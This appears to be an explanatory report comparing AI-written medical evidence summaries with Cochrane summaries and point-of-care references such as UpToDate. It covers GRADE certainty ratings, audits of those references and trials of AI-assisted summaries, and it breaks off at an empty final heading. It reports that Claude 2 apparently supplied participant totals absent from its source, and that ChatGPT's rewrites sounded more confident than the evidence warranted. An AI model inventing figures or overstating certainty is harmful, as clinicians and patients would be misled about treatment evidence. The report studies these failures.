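# AI Summaries of Medical Evidence Compared with Cochrane Summaries and Point-of-Care References

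## What an evidence summary must convey, and how GRADE rates certainty

A medical evidence summary briefly describes what research has found about a treatment, test or risk, for people who will not read the studies themselves. Human writers have produced these summaries for about thirty years. The best known come from Cochrane, an international non-profit that reviews health research, and from commercial references such as UpToDate and DynaMed. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now summarise the same evidence on request, and many clinicians and patients read those summaries instead.

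At a minimum, a summary of medical evidence must tell readers how large an effect is and how sure they can be of it. Much of the field rates that certainty with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). More than 110 organisations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted the system (Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt, 2024, *Assessing the certainty of the evidence in systematic reviews*).

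### From single trials to a summary

Evidence about a treatment ideally begins with a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people at random to the treatment or to something else so that the groups differ as little as possible in other ways. One trial rarely settles a question, so researchers also conduct systematic reviews, in which they find, appraise and combine all the research on one question by a stated method. They usually frame the question by population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO), on which Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues (2025) give detailed guidance. For example, "In adults with heart failure, does drug A, compared with placebo, reduce hospital admissions?" is specific enough to answer with a search, whereas "Does drug A work?" is too loose.

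The training slides in Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021) divide a review into ten steps. Reviewers begin by defining the question and planning the methods, then search for studies, collect data and assess each study for bias, and finally interpret the results and later update them. If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers run a meta-analysis, which pools the results statistically to give a best estimate of the effect and a 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies. They then rate the certainty of the evidence. Under Cochrane's standards for conducting reviews, two people should ideally do this independently and agree on every reason for lowering a rating.

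The results go into a "summary of findings" table. In *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) limit the table to seven outcomes, both good and bad, and say each row should give the relative and absolute effect, the number of studies and participants, the certainty rating and the reasons for that rating. This table is the most useful page of a review for checking a summary, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

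Each Cochrane systematic review has a plain language summary for lay readers. The main text of a review may run to 12,000 words and the summary to 850. Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues, in *Reporting the review*, make the review authors responsible for keeping results, caveats and conclusions consistent between the two. It is less settled who should write the summary. A Cochrane report on a pilot scheme considered having review authors write it and trained editorial staff check it, or giving the job to an editor, a consumer representative or a professional writer. Translators work on the summary more than on any other part of a review, and Cochrane training material warns that it may be the only form in which some people see the evidence.

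A curated point-of-care reference is an edited, regularly updated clinical reference for use during patient care, such as UpToDate, DynaMed or BMJ Best Practice. Each entry covers a whole clinical topic, so it may draw on many reviews, trials and guidelines. According to the Netter Library, the medical library of Quinnipiac University in the United States, subject experts write each UpToDate entry and declare their conflicts of interest, other experts and peer reviewers check it, and the page shows the dates of the last update and the last literature search. UpToDate's authors also make and grade treatment recommendations, which Cochrane's summary writers are not allowed to do.

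### What Cochrane requires of a plain language summary

Cochrane's current rules for plain language summaries come from three writers it hired in 2020 and 2021, who had produced more than 160 summaries between them. Their *Template and guidance for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary* (Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes, 2022) specifies 400 to 850 words under fixed headings. Two or three key messages come first, since some people will read nothing else, and these must mention unwanted effects or state that the studies did not report any. The writer then explains the condition, what the reviewers wanted to find out and what they did. The results section gives the number of studies and people, how long the studies lasted and who paid for them. The summary ends with the limitations of the evidence and the month and year of the search.

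The prohibitions in Cochrane's guidance matter just as much for the comparisons with AI. Writers may not recommend for or against a treatment, add anything that is not in the review, or pick out only the most interesting results. They must leave out risk ratios and confidence intervals. They must also avoid the phrases "low-certainty evidence" and "high-certainty evidence", because readers told Cochrane that these were hard to understand. Instead, they use plain sentences, with simple numbers where possible. In the guidance's example on giving up smoking, 10 of every 100 people might succeed with nicotine e-cigarettes, compared with 6 of 100 using nicotine replacement or nicotine-free e-cigarettes, and 4 of 100 with behavioural support alone or no support. Writers also explain reasons for doubt in everyday words, such as saying that the studies were very small instead of using the term "imprecision".

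As a result, readers learn how certain a finding is only from a word such as "may" or "probably" and from a paragraph on limitations further down. If a writer drops the "may" from a key message, a reader in a hurry will see no sign of doubt.

### How GRADE reaches a rating

Certainty of evidence is how confident one can be that the true effect lies close to the estimate, or on one side of a stated threshold. GRADE rates certainty at four levels, which the *Saudi Clinical Practice Guideline for the Assessment and Management* of low back pain describes as follows: with high certainty the true effect is close to the estimate, with moderate certainty it is likely to be similar, with low certainty it may differ substantially, and with very low certainty it probably differs markedly.

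Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome separately. Schünemann and colleagues give a table on compression stockings for long flights, from a review of nine trials. The evidence that stockings prevent symptomless clots in the deep veins is of high certainty. For clots in surface veins, certainty is moderate because the confidence interval includes a small increase. For swelling, it is low because the researchers used an unvalidated measure and knew who had worn the stockings. "The evidence on stockings is good" would not be entirely false, but it would be a poor summary because it omits these differences.

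Reviewers have to decide what they are rating before they rate its certainty. Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt illustrate this with a meta-analysis of six observational studies in which people who ate breakfast cereal died less often. The risk ratio was 0.85, or 19 fewer deaths per 1,000 people, with an interval from 30 fewer to 10 fewer. The certainty that eating cereal prevents deaths is very low, but the certainty that cereal eaters die less often, for whatever reason, is moderate. The rating can also depend on how large an effect must be to count as important. The whole interval lies on the side of fewer deaths, but if only a reduction of at least 15 per 1,000 counts as important, it also includes unimportant effects.

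In GRADE, evidence about the effect of a treatment starts at high certainty if it comes from randomised trials and at low certainty if it comes from any other design, because people who choose a treatment tend to differ from people who do not, and statistical adjustment never fully removes the difference. Reviewers then consider five reasons for rating down, each of which can lower the certainty by one level, or by two if the concern is very serious.

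Risk of bias concerns flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as failing to conceal who would get which treatment or losing patients to follow-up. Under *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), part of a series on a simplified version of GRADE, reviewers sort the studies into low and high risk. If the high-risk studies carry more than 55% or 65% of the statistical weight, the rating normally drops. If the low-risk studies provide enough evidence and their results differ from those of the high-risk studies, reviewers use the low-risk studies alone and don't lower the rating. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, for example, patients given the drugs left hospital 1.0 day sooner in the low-risk studies and 4.4 days sooner in the high-risk studies, and the reviewers used the 1.0-day figure. Reviewers also choose how many flaws make a study high risk. Review teams have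 used one, two and three, and Guyatt and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever establish the right number.

Inconsistency means that the studies' results differ for unexplained reasons, as with the cereal studies, some of which pointed towards more deaths. Indirectness means that the studies address a related but different question, because they enrolled different patients or measured a stand-in for the outcome that matters, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. Publication bias arises when disappointing results go unpublished. Guyatt and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were not published and 11 were published as if they had been positive.

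The remaining reason to lower a certainty rating is imprecision. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lets reviewers choose between two thresholds: no effect at all, or the minimal important difference, which is the smallest change that patients would regard as important. If the confidence interval crosses the chosen threshold, the rating drops one level. If it stretches from an important benefit to an important harm, the rating usually drops two. The rating can also drop one level when the interval doesn't cross the threshold, if the effect looks implausibly large and the trials were small, because early results of that kind often fail to hold up. The wording of the summary sometimes helps decide the rating, since reviewers who are unsure whether to lower it by one level or two are advised to consider whether "likely" or "may" would give readers the better impression, and to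 rate accordingly.

The certainty of observational evidence can also be rated up. A risk ratio above 2 or below 0.5 may raise it one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 may raise it two, since hidden differences between the groups are unlikely to produce effects of that size. The link between putting babies to sleep on their fronts and sudden infant death, with an odds ratio of about 4.5, qualifies for one level. A dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment brings more of the effect, is another reason to rate up, but it can mislead. Pancreatic cancer once seemed to rise with coffee drinking because heavy smokers drink more coffee. Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt list a third reason, omitted from the simplified version, which applies when the effect appears even though the remaining distortions would tend to hide it.

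### The standard wording for each level

Once reviewers have a rating and an estimate, GRADE offers them ready-made sentences. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, built a grid in which the certainty determines the qualifier and the size of the effect determines the rest. In shortened form, for a treatment X that lowers the risk of something:

| Certainty | Large effect | Moderate effect | Small but important effect | Trivial effect or none |
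|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | X results in a large reduction | X reduces it | X reduces it slightly | X results in little to no difference |
| Moderate | X probably results in a large reduction | X probably reduces it | X probably reduces it slightly | X probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | X may result in a large reduction | X may reduce it | X may reduce it slightly | X may result in little to no difference |
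| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain |

Writers can use "likely" instead of "probably", and "the evidence suggests" instead of "may". When certainty is very low, they may still name a direction of effect if they state the uncertainty immediately afterwards. They should choose the column using only the best estimate, because the certainty rating already accounts for the width of the interval.

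There is a strong case for stating both size and certainty, and 84 of the 85 people who answered that question in a survey by Santesso and colleagues agreed with doing so. The survey gives weaker support for these particular words. Most respondents were specialists in review or guideline methods and only 13% described themselves as readers of reviews, so it mainly shows what experts find acceptable. The team had planned to revise any phrase that 40% of respondents rejected, but it kept "suggests" for low-certainty evidence even though 57% rejected it. Several respondents also complained that "may" implies "may not". Pitcher and colleagues, who adopted a version of the grid for Cochrane's summaries, acknowledge that people understand the words differently, that "probably" has no single translation in Chinese, and that "may" has at least three in French. They insist only that a writer use the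 same qualifier for the same level of certainty throughout.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a systematic review pools several randomised trials of drug A against placebo in adults with heart failure. One of its outcomes is hospital admission within a year. Without the drug, 100 of every 1,000 people are admitted. The pooled risk ratio is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.04.

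To turn the ratio into people, one multiplies it by the baseline risk:

- best estimate: 100 × 0.80 = 80 per 1,000, or 20 fewer;
- lower end of the interval: 100 × 0.62 = 62 per 1,000, or 38 fewer;
- upper end of the interval: 100 × 1.04 = 104 per 1,000, or 4 more.

The trials were randomised, so the evidence starts at high. In most of them the doctors who decided on admissions knew who was taking the drug, which could have swayed them, and the reviewers take off one level for risk of bias. They have set the minimal important difference at 10 admissions per 1,000. The best estimate, 20 fewer, is beyond that, but the interval runs back across it and past zero, so they take off another level for imprecision. They do not take off two, because 4 more admissions fall short of an important harm. Had they set the threshold at 3 per 1,000, those same 4 admissions would have counted as an important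 harm, and the evidence would probably have ended at very low. With no concerns about inconsistency, indirectness or publication bias, the result is low certainty. The reviewers regard 20 fewer per 1,000 as a moderate effect, and the sentence follows from the grid:

> Compared with placebo, drug A may reduce hospital admissions over one year. About 80 people in 1,000 go into hospital with the drug and about 100 in 1,000 without it (20 fewer, range 38 fewer to 4 more).

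A plain language summary would leave out the range and explain that confidence is low because doctors knew who was taking the drug and the trials were too small to estimate the effect precisely.

The shorter summary "Drug A may reduce hospital admissions" is accurate, and "may" is the right word. But it doesn't tell the reader whether the drug prevents admission for 2 or 200 people in every 1,000, over what period, or why the effect is uncertain. These omissions would lower its score only if the assessment measured completeness as well as accuracy.

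"Drug A reduces hospital admissions by 20%" gives the correct figure but is an overstatement, meaning that it words the effect more strongly than its certainty rating allows. "Reduces" is the wording for high-certainty evidence, and the evidence from these trials is rated two levels lower. The percentage can also mislead, because for people whose baseline risk is 10 per 1,000, a 20% reduction means 2 fewer admissions per 1,000. A writer might make the opposite error and, because the confidence interval includes 1, write that "drug A had no significant effect". Readers would take this to mean that the drug does not work, a reading that Santesso and colleagues warn against.

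Schünemann and colleagues reproduce a table from a real review with a similar row, on probiotics for children taking antibiotics. For children over five, the risk ratio for diarrhoea is 0.81, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.21. The reviewers rated the certainty down to low for risk of bias and imprecision, and wrote that probiotics "may decrease" diarrhoea. For children under five, where the ratio is 0.41 and the interval is much narrower, they wrote "probably decreases".

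### Certainty and the strength of a recommendation

GRADE also rates the strength of recommendations, which people often confuse with the certainty of the evidence on an outcome. A guideline panel decides the strength of a recommendation by weighing benefits against harms and burdens, and by considering the certainty of the evidence and what patients value. Under *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), a panel makes a strong recommendation when the benefits clearly outweigh the harms and burdens, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. The *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment* of chronic lung allograft dysfunction, a disease of transplanted lungs, states that nearly all informed patients would follow a strong recommendation, while a substantial number would decline a conditional one.

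Low-certainty evidence leads to a conditional recommendation except in special circumstances, so a panel looking at drug A would most likely write "we suggest" and leave room for patients to refuse. High certainty does not guarantee a strong recommendation, because a drug can have a well-proven benefit and equally well-proven side effects that cancel it out. Recommending a drug therefore also requires a judgement about values. Cochrane plain language summaries contain no recommendations, so if a clinician asks an AI system "should I prescribe drug A?" and it answers directly, it has added a value judgement that the review authors never made.

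### How OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI produce answers

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are clinical AI tools, which use a language model to answer clinicians' questions. A language model on its own writes from patterns learned in training and can produce a fluent claim that has no source. Both products use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a store of medical documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes an answer from them.

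OpenEvidence, from a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, came out in 2023 and is free for health professionals in the United States. It retrieves from a store of medical literature, and the company has partnerships with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*. The links in an answer usefully let a doctor check it, but a model still generates the wording, and nobody reviews an answer before the doctor reads it. *OpenEvidence* (Philip and Kurian, 2026), a review for medical librarians, therefore overstates the benefit of retrieval when it says that retrieval overcomes fabrication. The review's comparison with ChatGPT used only a few questions and reported no scores.

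The company has disclosed little about how the tool works. According to the Netter Library, company representatives have said in interviews that it draws only on peer-reviewed literature, about 35 million publications as of February 2025. The librarians could not establish whether the tool uses full papers or only titles and abstracts, how soon it adds new papers, or whether it removes retracted ones. Access to full papers matters for certainty ratings because a review's summary of findings table, with the reasons for each rating, is in the body of the review and not in its abstract. The company also earns money from advertising and has published an advertising policy.

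UpToDate Expert AI comes from UpToDate's publisher, Wolters Kluwer, and draws on a much smaller collection, UpToDate's own articles. A doctor can trace an answer back to an entry with named authors, declared interests and a date, but the model writes the answer and those authors have not seen it. The choice of collection also affects how much the model has to work out. If it retrieves an UpToDate entry or a Cochrane review, someone has already weighed the evidence, and the model only needs to keep the qualifier. If it retrieves five trial reports instead, the model has to judge the certainty of the evidence itself, because searching doesn't supply a rating.

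## How good the human-written standards are

A language model that takes its conclusions from a Cochrane review or an UpToDate entry can be no better than that text. Researchers also use such texts to grade AI summaries, so any fault in them affects the scores. Auditors have examined these references repeatedly, but mostly for readability, completeness and speed of updating, and seldom to check whether the conclusions are right.

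### Audits of Cochrane's summaries

*Cochrane plain language summaries are highly heterogeneous* (Jelicic Kadic, Fidahic and colleagues, 2016) compared 1,738 summaries from March 2013 to January 2015 with the standards that Cochrane had issued just before. It scored the summaries on 14 items, and none met all of them. Average adherence was 57% among summaries of reviews that had found studies, and it ranged from 43% to 81% across Cochrane's editorial groups. Three quarters of the summaries were shorter than the recommended 400 words. One, on dehumidifiers for asthma, had three sentences and 46 words.

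Only 56% of the summaries discussed the quality of the studies, and 0.7% mentioned GRADE. The GRADE figure is less worrying, because a writer can convey how certain the evidence is without naming the system. The 44% that didn't discuss study quality are more worrying, because their readers couldn't tell why they should doubt a result.

Banić, Fidahić and colleagues (2022) assessed all 4,360 summaries of treatment reviews available by February 2019 in *Conclusiveness, linguistic characteristics and readability of Cochrane plain language summaries*. Using a standard readability formula, they estimated that the median summary requires 14.9 years of education, although Cochrane intends most people without a university education to understand its summaries. Readability formulas measure only features of the text, so they can't show whether a particular reader understood it.

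Two members of the team also sorted every summary by how firm its conclusion was. Only 425 (10%) firmly concluded that a treatment worked, that it didn't work or did harm, or that it was equal to the alternative. Another 1,184 (27%) leaned one way but cited weak evidence or a need for more research. In 438 cases (10%) the review had found no eligible studies, and the remaining 2,313 (53%) gave no opinion or an unclear one. Banić and colleagues report that 80% of summaries had no conclusive message. Their counts give that figure only if summaries of reviews without eligible studies aren't counted as inconclusive. Counting them raises it to 90%.

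A summary can be well written without reaching a firm conclusion. "Drug A may reduce hospital admissions" is correctly worded but would count as inconclusive. Some of the unclear summaries may also accurately describe very uncertain evidence. But before 2019, about half of the summaries had no discernible conclusion, and these can't serve as an answer key, whatever the reason.

Newer summaries seem to be clearer. Mijatović, Ursić and colleagues (2026), in *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness Using Transformer-Based Models*, merged the older categories into three and applied them to 213 summaries published between September 2024 and May 2025:

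| | Older summaries (to 2019) | Newer summaries (2024–25) |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusive | 10% | 21% |
| Inconclusive | 27% | 52% |
| Unclear, no opinion or no studies | 63% | 28% |

Cochrane's new template came out between the two periods and may explain some of the change. The change may also be partly due to the sorting, which was done by mostly different people in each period. Mijatović and colleagues acknowledge that these people may have applied the criteria differently.

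The two experts who classified the newer summaries often disagreed with each other. Researchers usually measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa for these experts was 0.57, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. If both raters used the three categories about as often as they appear in the final labels, they would agree on 39% of summaries by chance, and a kappa of 0.57 means they agreed on about 74%. So two people working from the same written definitions disagreed about how conclusive a summary was roughly one time in four. Phrases such as "may help" and "probably works" caused some of the disagreement.

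GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, matched the final labels on 74% of the summaries, also with a kappa of 0.57. Mijatović and colleagues' conclusion that it "mirrors expert-level judgment" is too generous, because the two kappas measure different things. The experts' kappa measures their agreement with each other, whereas the model's measures its agreement with labels that the experts helped to decide. On average, the experts would have matched those labels more than 74% of the time.

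None of these audits tested whether a summary agrees with the review it summarizes. Jelicic Kadic and colleagues left out Cochrane's standard on consistency because nobody can judge it from the summary alone, and the two later teams also classified the wording of the summaries. Their figures therefore don't measure how often human writers overstate the evidence. Some writers do overstate it, since Mijatović and colleagues cite earlier work that found conclusive statements based on low- or moderate-quality evidence.

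### Scores for point-of-care references

Audits of point-of-care references have mostly scored how publishers produce them. *A Review of Online Evidence-based Practice Point-of-Care Information Summary Providers* (Banzi, Liberati and colleagues, 2010) rated products on breadth, editorial policy and method of developing content. Alper (2010), then editor-in-chief of DynaMed, replied under the same title that the ratings of method relied on marketing material and on policies stated on publishers' websites. He had an obvious conflict of interest and had expected full marks, but his criticism is fair.

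A later round of the same project partly addressed the objection. In *Providing Doctors With High-Quality Information*, Kwag, González-Lorenzo and colleagues (2016) checked a random sample of topics in each of 23 products for named authors, declared conflicts of interest and an update in the past two years. Each product could earn up to 15 points for editorial quality and 15 for its method, including literature searching, critical appraisal and formal grading of evidence. The median scores were 12 for editorial quality and 11 for method. BMJ Best Practice, DynaMed and UpToDate scored the maximum on both and covered every disease category in the test of breadth.

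All three products scored at the top of every scale, so the scores cannot be used to rank them. The test of breadth was also easy, since a product needed to cover only one disease in a category to get credit for that category. More importantly, Kwag and colleagues did not compare any product's advice with the evidence. Even a reference with named authors, peer review and recent dates on every page could give wrong advice about a drug.

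The wider market is less impressive, as only 7 of the 23 products used a formal system to grade the strength of recommendations, although all claimed to be evidence-based. *The quality, breadth, and timeliness of content updating vary substantially* (Prorok, Iserman and colleagues, 2012) assessed ten online texts with a different, 11-item quality scale and also found large differences between them.

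### How quickly references go out of date

Two teams measured how quickly new evidence reached point-of-care references. Banzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2011), in *Speed of updating online evidence based point of care summaries*, collected 128 important systematic reviews in 2009 and checked every month whether five products had cited them. After nine months, DynaMed had cited 87% of the reviews, and each of the others had cited fewer than half. The median delay was about 8 weeks for DynaMed and 42 weeks for EBM Guidelines, a Finnish product. UpToDate and the other two were too slow for the team to calculate a median within the year of follow-up.

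Banzi and colleagues stress that speed is not the same as quality. They counted citations without judging whether the editors had understood the new review or changed any advice. Clinical Evidence, from which the BMJ Group developed Best Practice, was the slowest of the five, partly because it sent revisions back to the chapter's authors and often through peer review again. These steps may have produced better revisions, but nobody measured whether they did.

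Jeffery, Navarro and colleagues (2012), in *How Current Are Leading Evidence-Based Medical Textbooks?*, came closer to testing the advice itself. They checked 200 topics covered by four references for newer trials or reviews whose findings differed from the treatment recommendations. At least one such study existed for 23% of topics in DynaMed, 52% in UpToDate, 55% in PIER (a reference from the American College of Physicians) and 60% in Best Practice. In one case, Best Practice had last updated a topic in January 2009, and when the team checked in 2011, it still lacked the finding that a clotting drug was harmful in patients with bleeding in the brain.

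These percentages are upper limits on how much advice was outdated, at least for the studies the team searched, because one new study seldom justifies changing a recommendation. DynaMed's lead calls for some caution because Jeffery and colleagues work in a McMaster University unit that, according to Banzi and colleagues, has supported DynaMed's updating since late 2010. Jeffery and colleagues also drew the newer studies from that unit's database. However, DynaMed was well ahead in the data Banzi and colleagues collected before that support began.

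These measurements are all more than ten years old, so they are poor evidence about which product is most current today. *DynaMed* (Hilton, 2025), a review for librarians choosing between DynaMed and Best Practice, quotes DynaMed's promise of daily literature surveillance but does not repeat the measurements. The older figures do show that a well-run reference can lag behind the evidence on many topics at once.

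Cochrane reviews also go out of date, and Cochrane flags updates that change a review's conclusion. Banzi and colleagues found 60 reviews with that flag between April and December 2009. Because this count excludes updates that kept the same conclusion, it cannot show how likely any one conclusion is to change. But such changes mean that an AI system with access to newer trials may disagree with a Cochrane summary and be right. Reviews that found no studies are especially likely to become outdated, since this happens as soon as one eligible trial appears. A tester therefore needs to know when the reviewers last searched, but only 57% of the summaries that Jelicic Kadic and colleagues examined gave both the month and the year.

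### Whether UpToDate's strong recommendations follow GRADE

*UpToDate adherence to GRADE criteria for strong recommendations* (Agoritsas, Merglen and colleagues, 2017) examined all 9,451 graded recommendations in UpToDate. Half rested on low-certainty evidence and only about 10% on high-certainty evidence. UpToDate's editors mostly followed GRADE's advice, making 69% of the recommendations weak (an older term for conditional).

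The audit focused on 349 strong recommendations that rested on low-certainty evidence. GRADE allows this combination in five unusual situations. For example, low-certainty evidence suggests that clearing a stomach infection works about as well as radiotherapy or surgery for an early stomach lymphoma, and much better evidence shows that it does less harm, so a strong recommendation to treat the infection first is reasonable. Pairs of reviewers judged that 204 of the 349 fitted one of these situations. Another 47 were statements of good practice that needed no grade, 38 had better evidence than UpToDate had rated it, and the remaining 60 should have been weak recommendations.

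Those 60 make up 0.6% of all the recommendations, which is very good by the standards of the field. In earlier audits that Agoritsas and colleagues cite, about a third of the recommendations in World Health Organization (WHO) and Endocrine Society guidelines were strong ones based on low-certainty evidence. Reviewers thought 46% of these strong recommendations from the WHO and 27% from the Endocrine Society should have been weak.

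The audit was narrower than readers might assume from the 0.6% figure. The reviewers worked only from the evidence that UpToDate presented, so they would not have noticed a missing trial. They also didn't check the certainty ratings of the other 9,100 recommendations. Of the recommendations they did check, 29% had no statement about benefits and harms, and 13% had no citation. One of the researchers had been an UpToDate employee until 2016, and another received fees for training its editors in GRADE.

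The reviewers were experts in GRADE, yet their kappa on whether a recommendation was appropriate was only 0.46, and they had to discuss 43% of the cases. A team using the same scheme on the WHO guidelines had a kappa of 0.68. Agoritsas and colleagues suspect that the WHO's summary of findings tables led to the higher agreement, because UpToDate presents its evidence in prose and often leaves it unclear what a treatment is being compared with.

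### How often GRADE raters agree

Evidence on how consistently people rate certainty is mixed. In the GRADE group's pilot study, *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations*, 17 judges rated the evidence on twelve questions, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0 to 0.82. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013), 10 students and 15 members of the GRADE working group rated 16 outcomes twice, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, the students improved from 0.31 to 0.66 and the GRADE members from 0.27 to 0.72. Without GRADE, the experts were no more consistent than the students. These conditions were probably favourable, because many of the researchers had helped to develop GRADE and the raters had just completed two training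 exercises.

Results from ordinary review work are worse. In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) had pairs of experienced reviewers independently rate the evidence in three of their own reviews. Kappa for the overall rating was 0.44 for a review on bronchiolitis and 0.18 for one on pain after hip fracture. They could not calculate kappa for a review on shoulder surgery, but the pair agreed on 58% of ratings.

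Imprecision was the most consistent source of disagreement, with a kappa of about 0.2 in every review. Raters had to decide how large an effect must be to matter, and many outcomes had no accepted threshold. Judging imprecision was even harder without a meta-analysis, because there was no single confidence interval to examine. Raters also disagreed about how to combine quality scores for individual studies into one judgement on bias, and about whether to rate a single weak study "low" or "very low".

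Wu, Chung and colleagues, in *CHIMERAS showed better inter-rater reliability and inter-consensus reliability than GRADE*, tested agreement between raters on 100 Cochrane reviews. GRADE's reliability was 0.38 for individuals and 0.52 for pairs who had agreed on a joint rating. The figures for CHIMERAS were 0.54 and 0.78, but the team had developed that system and so had an interest in its success. Raters using GRADE put 77% of the reviews at low or very low certainty, compared with 10% for those using CHIMERAS. Higher agreement doesn't show that CHIMERAS is more accurate, since raters can consistently apply a rule that is too lenient.

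Small teams can agree well when they apply GRADE. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a 2026 overview of reviews, one reviewer worked with each of three colleagues in turn, and the kappas for their agreement on GRADE ratings were 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. However, people who work together tend to develop shared habits, and another team might have different ones.

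### What this means for a benchmark

A benchmark that scores AI answers by their agreement with published conclusions can rank a less accurate system higher if some of those conclusions are wrong. Suppose a reference is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions. An AI that answers every question correctly scores 90. Another AI repeats all ten of the reference's mistakes and answers 85 of the other 90 questions correctly. It scores 95, although only 85 of its answers are right. This is most likely to happen when the AI has seen the reference, in training or through a search, and repeats it.

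Disagreement between experts also limits how closely an AI's ratings can be expected to match theirs. If a set of ratings has reliability r and its errors are random, even a perfect rater's judgements will correlate with it at only √r. That limit is about 0.72 (√0.52) for the joint ratings in the study by Wu and colleagues, and about 0.85 (√0.72) for the trained GRADE members in the study by Mustafa and colleagues. An AI whose certainty ratings correlate at 0.70 with published ones could therefore be close to the best possible result or well short of it, depending on how reliable the published ratings are. But human errors are not entirely random, so a model trained on one group's ratings can learn that group's habits and exceed the limit without judging the evidence any better.

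The usual reply is that a published, reasoned reference is still the best standard available, and there are good reasons to agree. The obvious alternative is to ask a panel of doctors for their opinions, but in Mustafa and colleagues' study, unaided ratings were much less reliable than those made with GRADE. *An overview of the GRADE approach and a peek at the future* lists explicit and comprehensive criteria among the system's main strengths. Reviewers must give a reason each time they lower a rating, so a critic can find where they went wrong, which isn't possible with an unexplained expert opinion.

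Raters usually settle their differences. The judges in the pilot study resolved most of theirs easily, and Agoritsas and colleagues needed a third person for only 12 of 349 recommendations. But such agreement is weaker support for the standards than it seems, because two people can settle on an answer that another pair would reject. Wu and colleagues found that joint ratings were more reliable than individual ones, but Mustafa and colleagues found no improvement.

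The reply is most convincing for a recent Cochrane review with a full summary of findings table that gives reasons for each rating, and much less convincing for an old plain language summary with no clear conclusion. Even with the best references, a tester should compare the reasons behind the AI's rating and the published one before marking a disagreement as an error. If the reviewers lowered the certainty by two levels for imprecision and the AI lowered it by one, the AI may have made a mistake, or it may have used a different but equally reasonable threshold.

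## Trials of AI-written plain language summaries

In a trial with readers, researchers test how well lay people understand a summary, whereas a benchmark compares an AI's answer with a published conclusion. The comprehension test still needs correct answers, which researchers take from one recent review. Readers of the AI-written and human-written summaries answer the same questions.

Three recent studies have taken this approach, and their results seem to conflict. One found that readers understood both kinds of summary equally well. Another found that readers rated the AI's summaries higher, but it didn't test understanding. The third found that readers rated the two kinds about the same but understood the AI's summaries less well.

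### Early studies without readers

The first studies of AI-written summaries relied on the researchers' own judgement. In *The use of a large language model to create plain language summaries* (2024), Ovelman, Kugley and colleagues used Claude 2, which Anthropic released in July 2023, to write plain language summaries from the executive summaries of ten evidence reviews from a US government agency. Three of the ten plain language summaries reported the results correctly, four had minor errors and three had a major error. In all three, the major error was a total number of participants that the executive summary did not give. The team's follow-up prompt asked for patient numbers whenever a first draft lacked them, which may have led the model to invent one.

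Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan (2025), in *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries*, had ChatGPT-4 rewrite the abstracts of 275 Cochrane reviews on cancer treatment. When they asked for a sixth-grade reading level, the typical result required 8.2 years of education and was 240 words long, compared with 13.1 years and 364 words for the published summaries. The researchers classified each conclusion as conclusive, inconclusive or unclear, and ChatGPT's rewriting never changed the category.

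These categories are too broad to catch most overstatement. A finding counted as conclusive if it rested on moderate- or high-quality evidence, so ChatGPT could have changed "probably reduces" to "reduces" without changing the category. Even so, its tone became more confident. On a scale that uses word choice to estimate how authoritative a writer sounds, the median score was 50.0 for the published summaries and 67.2 for the simplified ones. It rose to 80.3 when the researchers asked for a more emotional version.

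### How HIET-1 produced its summaries

*Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews* (Devane, Pope and colleagues, 2026) reports HIET-1, a trial run from the University of Galway in Ireland that tested AI-assisted summaries on the public. The researchers recruited 465 adults in September 2025 through Prolific, a website where people sign up for research studies. They randomly assigned each person to read either three AI-assisted summaries or the three published Cochrane summaries of the same reviews.

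The trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Which works better* (2025), lists the United States as the country of recruitment. The trial excluded people with health training and people who rated their own English reading below 7 out of 10. It therefore provides little evidence about people who read poorly, who probably need plain language most.

ChatGPT drafted the AI-assisted summaries, and people then did a good deal of work on them. Devane, Pope and colleagues (2025) set out the steps in a protocol published under the same title. They wrote a detailed prompt based on Cochrane's guidance, asking for an eighth-grade reading level, a maximum of 850 words and a clear statement of certainty. They planned to give the model the text of each review without its published plain language summary, and to choose reviews that came out after the model's training so that it could not repeat a summary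 from its training data.

Two experts then checked each draft against a checklist and could ask for up to three rounds of changes. An expert edited the result, a member of the public commented on it, and a second expert confirmed that it met the standards. During these checks, the team found and corrected numerical errors in the AI's work before the trial began.

HIET-1 therefore tested a way for an organisation such as Cochrane to produce summaries. It didn't test the summaries patients get by pasting a review into a chatbot, because no participant read an uncorrected draft. The trial also can't show whether the method saves time, because the team planned to record how long the AI-assisted summaries took but had no such figures for the published ones.

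### Comprehension and the non-inferiority margin

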